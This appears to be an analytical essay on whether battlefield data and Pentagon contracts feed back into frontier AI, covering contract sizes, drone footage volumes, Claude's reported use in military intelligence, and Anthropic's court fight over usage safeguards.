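The Pentagon's awards to frontier AI companies are small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 its AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extrapolates investments of more than $100 billion for frontier training in 2030. The four awards would total at most $800 million, less than 1% of that.

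The government's indirect influence is larger. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is many times the value of the contract. A laboratory might therefore change a product to keep the Pentagon's approval even if it hardly needed the Pentagon's money.

*Demand* from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, is probably small next to commercial demand. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that up to 3 million people have access to the platform. If each of them used 10,000 tokens a day (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word), the total would be 30 billion tokens a day. Google's systems for outside developers were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in the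 second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), so they would process that daily total in less than a minute and a half.

The work is also mostly administrative. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists summarizing policy documents, drafting contracts and writing internal reports, tasks an AI laboratory can also learn about from any large insurance company.

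The comparison is just as lopsided for hardware. If Nvidia sold a million of its small $249 computers for robots and drones, it would bring in $249 million, about 0.2% of its $130.5 billion revenue in the year to January 2025. Drone makers could still inspire a useful design, but Nvidia has much stronger reasons to design for its data-center customers.

The influence of *people* is harder to measure. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that a contract amendment of February 27, 2026 lets OpenAI send engineers to support combatant commands. The Intercept, which published the article, sued to obtain the documents. In June 2025, the US Army made four current or former technology executives, two of them from OpenAI, part-time officers in its reserve. An engineer who spends six months with a headquarters may learn exactly where the model fails and bring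 that knowledge back to the company, even if rules restrict what data the company can use.

### How much is 500,000 hours of footage?

Enabled Intelligence's collection of half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine will help train drones, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). YouTube receives that much video in about 17 hours, based on an often-quoted figure from about 2019 of 500 hours uploaded every minute.

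YouTube probably now receives half a million hours of video in less than 17 hours. It said in April 2025 that people were uploading 20 million videos a day. At the old rate, those videos would average just over two minutes each, and a longer average would mean a faster rate.

Measured against a model's training data, the footage looks less trivial. Google's Gemini models have typically turned one second of video into about 260 tokens, so the collection would come to

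500,000 × 3,600 × 260 ≈ 470 billion tokens

That is about 1.3% of the 36 trillion tokens that the Chinese company Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models in 2025. But many of the frames are nearly identical, so a laboratory would probably discard most of them. Ukraine's 5 million labeled frames are less repetitive. They equal about a third of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, which academics began building for vision research in the 2000s.

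Could rarity make up for size? It depends on how often the rare skill is useful:

overall gain = share of tasks that need the skill × improvement on those tasks

Suppose one request in 10,000 requires a model to spot a hidden vehicle from the air, and training on combat footage raises its accuracy on those requests from 40% to 90%. Its overall accuracy rises by 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice. Now suppose the model also learns a broader skill from the footage, such as recognizing objects that someone has tried to disguise. If 1% of requests need that skill and accuracy on them rises by only 5 percentage points, overall accuracy rises by 0.05 points, ten times as much.

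So the footage would be most valuable to a frontier laboratory if models could learn a general skill from it. It includes a long, unusual record of people changing how objects look to defeat recognition software. Researchers who study distribution shift might learn a lot from this record, particularly if the labels include dates. Another 500,000 hours of battlefield footage would probably add very little to an ordinary chatbot.

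### What the laboratories credit for their progress

Google has published more than most about why its latest models improved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organizational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from AI itself, though it found AI automating some parts of the work.

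A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems that help improve their successors were a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases, according to a summary of the interview in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). His account gives AI more of the credit than the earlier one, though the two may describe different months. Neither lists military data as a factor.

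Google's spending fits the emphasis on computing power. In *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, 龙 reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called having enough computing power to stay at the frontier non-negotiable and said Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue as a result. Pichai added that some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them towards more efficient algorithms. Google evidently faces the same pressure as Ukrainian developers, even though it is not at war.

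Fortune also links one of Google's releases to months of investment in coding and reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts. Coding and reinforcement learning give a laboratory all three supposed advantages of combat. Feedback is fast because a program either passes or fails its tests, often within seconds. Security testers and ordinary users act as opponents by constantly looking for ways to make the model misbehave. And a failed attempt at a coding exercise uses only a little electricity, so the model can fail millions of times.

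A drone crew often needs more than 20 minutes to find out whether one attack worked. Combat may well provide faster feedback than a peacetime weapons program, but that feedback is far slower than in a frontier laboratory's own training methods.

Companies have reasons not to advertise military help, so their silence is only modest evidence that they received none. Their explanations are also too broad to rule out a small contribution from almost any source. But if battlefield data had produced a large jump in a general model, rival laboratories would probably be competing openly for that data, as they do for chips.

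### Frontier models go to war

Much more has moved in the other direction, from frontier AI to the battlefield. The US reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and in its attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from March that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, summarizing *MIT Technology Review*, says Claude is used to answer questions in classified settings, including to analyze targets in Iran.

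These reports show that Claude, a frontier model, was used in wartime intelligence work. They don't make clear whether it suggested new targets, summarized what analysts already knew about existing ones, or did both. None describes Claude steering a weapon.

They also reveal a weakness in the feedback. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he didn't know. A Ukrainian drone maker can usually find out from the crew why a drone missed, but a laboratory that doesn't know whether its model was used in an attack can't correct any mistakes the model made.

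### What the contracts allow

According to The Intercept, the companies agreed under the four July 2025 contracts to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They would also brief the Pentagon on what their models could do, and could receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats in return. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

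The laboratories also set limits. Anthropic's pilot contract prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Just Security article quoted in beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Pentagon wanted to remove those restrictions before it extended the deal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that emails released by a court show the two sides were fighting over these safeguards, not access to the model.

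Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The courts have since split:

| Date | Ruling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety |
| September 25, 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upheld the other, 2–1 | The Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses |

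The August decision also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) covers that decision in more detail. The September decision left Anthropic blacklisted from military contracts, and the company said it might ask the full appeals court to review the ruling.

The disagreement is partly about reliability. Anthropic said that AI is not yet dependable enough for autonomous weapons, and Ukrainian officers told CSIS's researcher something similar about their own software. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, worried instead that a restricted model might shut down during an important operation. Both dangers are real. More testing could reduce mistaken attacks, while fewer restrictions would reduce refusals but might make some mistakes more likely.

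Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms or negotiated their own. By May 2026 eight of them, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still permits any use the government considers legal. Much of the agreement remains secret, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right.

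The same article describes a contract document under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract but later withdrew that confirmation, and the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Even by OpenAI's account, the military asked for a different model from the one the public gets. But making a model refuse less often only loosens a restriction and does not improve its ability to reason or recognize vehicles.

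### Does anything come back?

Two of the companies say they keep data from everyday military use out of training. Google Cloud (2025) states that the Pentagon's data on GenAI.mil is never used to train Google's *public* models. OpenAI makes a similar promise about the platform, and Fortune (2026) reports that data from ChatGPT Mil, the military version, stays inside its own environment. These commitments apply to one platform for unclassified work and don't cover everything learned on classified networks.

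A laboratory could also learn from military use without breaking such a promise. Suppose the Pentagon gives it a test that requires combining 40 conflicting reports about a convoy, and its model does badly. Engineers could write thousands of new exercises about conflicting delivery records or medical notes, train the next model on those and release it to everyone. They would have used the military test result to choose what to work on, without adding any military data to the training set. The exchange described in the contracts permits this, but no laboratory is known to have said that a general model improved this way.

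The closest public statement came in December 2024, before the contracts, when OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on drone defense and said that the models involved would train on Anduril's library of drone-threat data. The plan was for models with a specific military purpose. The statement didn't establish that the data came mainly from combat, or that it would improve ChatGPT.

According to The Decoder, *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was considering secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could be used to process such material but not trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and would first test how well the models performed with unclassified material.

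That would open the data channel, but mainly into separate military models. Developers can't simply transfer what a classified model has learned to a public one, because the public model's answers might then reveal secrets. Techniques could move to public models more easily. If engineers found a better way to train models on long, contradictory intelligence reports, they could probably use it on legal files without revealing any of the reports.

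### Robots could change the calculation

The best argument for a larger effect in future comes from robotics. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but a robot has to learn how its movements change the physical world. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of data for learning this as a traditional bottleneck, though open datasets are partly relieving it. The paper also describes *vision-language-action models*, which take in pictures and instructions and predict the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

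The drone collection's 500,000 hours is a lot for this field. The robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of robots handling objects, just over half as much, and that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, Generalist would have passed 500,000 hours by mid-April 2026, two months before Enabled Intelligence launched its dataset.

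The comparison also depends on whether Ukraine kept the pilots' control signals along with the video. Video shows where a drone went, but a model that learns to fly needs data on what the pilot did with the controls at each moment. If Ukraine has both, it has a record of skilled people flying through wind, smoke and interference. Otherwise, researchers would have to infer the control movements from the video, which is possible but less accurate.

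Some defense companies are already working on this type of model. In February 2025 Helsing, which makes the HX-2 drone and supplies Ukraine, and the French AI laboratory Mistral announced that they would develop vision-language-action models for defense together. Helsing would then be sharing problems, and perhaps engineers, with a laboratory that also builds general-purpose models. Mistral could use something learned from a drone to build a better warehouse robot, for example. This kind of link between military and civilian AI scarcely existed in 2022.

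There are strong reasons to expect less transfer to civilian and frontier AI. The encryption that CSIS found on Ukrainian drone software keeps out civilian developers as well as Russia. The models also do narrow jobs on tiny chips. YOLOv8n, a small open-source object detector that can run on a drone, has about 3 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model released in 2025, has about a trillion, over 300,000 times as many. A technique that saves memory on YOLOv8n may be useless on Kimi K2, and frontier laboratories already employ people to make large models cheaper to run.

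Data from a flying drone might help another drone inspect a bridge, but it would be much less useful to a robot that has to fold laundry, because it contains little about using hands. On present evidence, battlefield methods are therefore more likely to reach civilian drones than household robots, and more likely to reach household robots than chatbots.

### How to recognize a transfer

If a laboratory listed combat data among a model's sources and reported how much worse the model did without it, that would be better evidence of a transfer than a new contract with an army. A contract would be poor evidence because the army could simply be buying what the laboratory already makes.

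Patents could reveal a slower kind of transfer. Researchers could look for civilian firms that later cite patents from companies that received grants from Ukraine's Brave1, much as Gross and Sampat traced wartime research contracts. This method would probably miss many links, because secrecy would hide some for years and much software never appears in a patent.

A direct experiment could show more quickly whether combat data improves a civilian skill. Researchers could train two copies of a vision model for search-and-rescue drones, one on Avengers' labeled frames and one on the same number of civilian aerial pictures, and compare how often each finds a person under trees. They could do the training inside Avengers Labs but would need permission to take the finished model out for civilian use.
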